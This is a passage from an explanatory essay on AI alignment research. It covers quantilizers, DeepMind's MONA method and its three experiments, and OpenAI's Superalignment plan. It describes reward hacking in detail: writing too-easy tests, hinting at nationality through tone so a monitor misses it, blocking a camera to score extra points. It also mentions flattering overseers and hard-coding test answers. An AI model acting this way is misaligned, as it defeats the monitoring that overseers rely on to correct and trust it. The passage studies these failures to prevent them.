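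MIRI also reports that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Repetition is dangerous because the added risk can compound with each choice. Suppose a harmful scheme takes three steps, and a person would take each one 1% of the time. A person would complete the scheme once in a million tries (0.01³). A quantilizer that chooses one step at a time from the top 1% of options will complete it every time if each harmful step ranks highest. Choosing among whole plans limits the chance to one in 10,000, but the system then has to rank complete plans before it has seen how any of the steps turn out.

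### Rewarding plans that people approve

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed the DeepMind method that Byrnes finds too limiting. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action if it leads to high rewards later, even when nobody understands why it worked. MONA strengthens an action according to

reward now + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer can be a person or a model of one, and can take as long as necessary, but mustn't look at what actually happened. An agent can still follow a long plan, provided each step looks worthwhile to the overseer in advance.

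The method targets multi-step cheating, in which an agent's early action sets up a reward it collects later. In the first experiment, a Google language model read a programming task, wrote ten tests for it and then wrote a program. It earned reward for correct tests, then for a program that passed them, but nobody checked whether the tests covered the whole task. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were correct but too easy, such as a set in which every test had the same right answer. It earned high reward, but its programs did badly on a hidden set of better tests.

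The version trained with MONA earned less reward but did better on the hidden tests, although the same behaviour got the same score in both versions. Both versions tried choosing easy tests during training, but only ordinary training let the reward for the finished program reinforce that earlier choice.

In the second experiment, the model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it based only on the summary. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the correct decision always matched nationality, but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality.

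With ordinary training, the model scored higher than is possible without knowing nationality, yet it hardly ever triggered the monitor. It had learned to hint at nationality through tone. It described the loan as small compared with a Welsh applicant's income, but stressed how little money an English applicant with identical finances had left over. The version trained with MONA scored about as high as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application didn't affect its decisions.

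In the third, a simple agent moved boxes on a grid and earned a point for each one it pushed into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the game after the first box went in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed in both. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended. Less accurate approval made the MONA agent less reliable, but letting it look a few steps ahead could compensate without leading to cheating.

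The cheating came back when approval depended on results. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's opinion of each summary with a score based on results. A fixed copy of the model made a decision from the summary, and the summary received that decision's score. Hints about nationality soon reappeared in the summaries. The original method is safer here because it relies on prejudgement and ignores outcomes, which is close to the opposite of what Silver and Sutton advise.

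MONA gives up good strategies that nobody would approve. Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, for a MONA agent to learn. They still expect MONA to produce systems better than people at some tasks.

The three experiments don't measure how much useful performance the method sacrifices. In all of them, the reward that MONA gave up came from cheating, so losing it was an improvement. A test on a task with a legitimate strategy that baffles humans, like those in Go, would measure the sacrifice.

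MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. A model can still flatter its overseer or write a program that lists the expected test answers, much like the fake compiler in *SpecBench*. Developers can make each step as large as they can reliably judge, but larger steps give the model more room to hide cheating. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers of current systems to try better monitoring first and to keep MONA for systems whose cheating people can no longer detect.

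### A researcher at roughly human level

In 2023, OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team that would first build a roughly human-level AI able to do alignment research. The team would then use that AI to help work out how to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. OpenAI aimed to solve that problem within four years, by mid-2027, and promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured at the time of the announcement. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, explained the plan to Filan in episode 24 of the podcast AXRP.

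Leike wanted a system good enough to help with research but not good enough to be dangerous. His team could test how well a model lies or copies itself out of the company's computers, and compare the results with how useful it was for research. An AI built for research could be less capable than the best possible AI because, unlike a chatbot, it wouldn't have to compete for customers.

The training would have had something in common with MONA. Leike suggested giving the AI small, well-defined tasks, such as proposing the next experiment after a paper. People would reward a proposal if it looked promising, without waiting years to see whether the research succeeded.

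Human level is a hard place to stop, though, because an AI doesn't reach it on every task at once. Leike himself said that the language models of 2023 were far better than people at translation and recalling facts, and worse at arithmetic. He therefore expected AI to take over one kind of task at a time rather than whole jobs. A system that matches a good researcher overall could be much better than any person at some of the skills that make it dangerous.

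Filan raised the related objection that an AI doing original alignment research has to be creative, plan ahead and understand how an AI might deceive people, and that this combination may already be dangerous. If the team can make such a system safe, it may have already solved much of the problem it wanted the system to solve. Leike called this an empirical question, because nobody knows in which order the skills will appear. He also expected people to have time to use the AI researcher before it could produce a much more capable successor, since large training runs take months.

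Copying makes the level of a single system even less informative. A thousand copies of a human-level researcher, each working ten times as fast as a person, would do more work in a day than one person could do in 27 years. No human team could read all of that work. Leike accepted that people couldn't check everything and would miss important bugs, so he wanted AI to help.

Leike's hopes for faster research depended on automating almost all of it. If AI does 99% of the tasks and people spend all their time on the remaining 1%, the same staff can produce 100 times as much. If AI does 99.9%, they can produce 1,000 times as much.

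By late 2026, companies had reached neither figure. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision. By Leike's arithmetic, handing over 26% of the work would raise output by only about a third (1/0.74 = 1.35), though Claude probably also speeds up work that people lead. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Because it covers AI research in general, it doesn't show whether alignment research is gaining more than the work that makes AI more capable, as Leike hoped it would.

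The agents that worked on weak labels were a small version of OpenAI's plan, and people needed the correct answers to catch their cheating.

The speed of the increase may matter more than the 26% itself. Anthropic estimates that AI led less than 1% of the work in February, six months earlier. The share of work an AI leads isn't the same as its level of ability, but such a fast rise suggests that AIs that do research may not stay at roughly human level for long. People would have only that time to check the AIs' work before more capable successors arrived.
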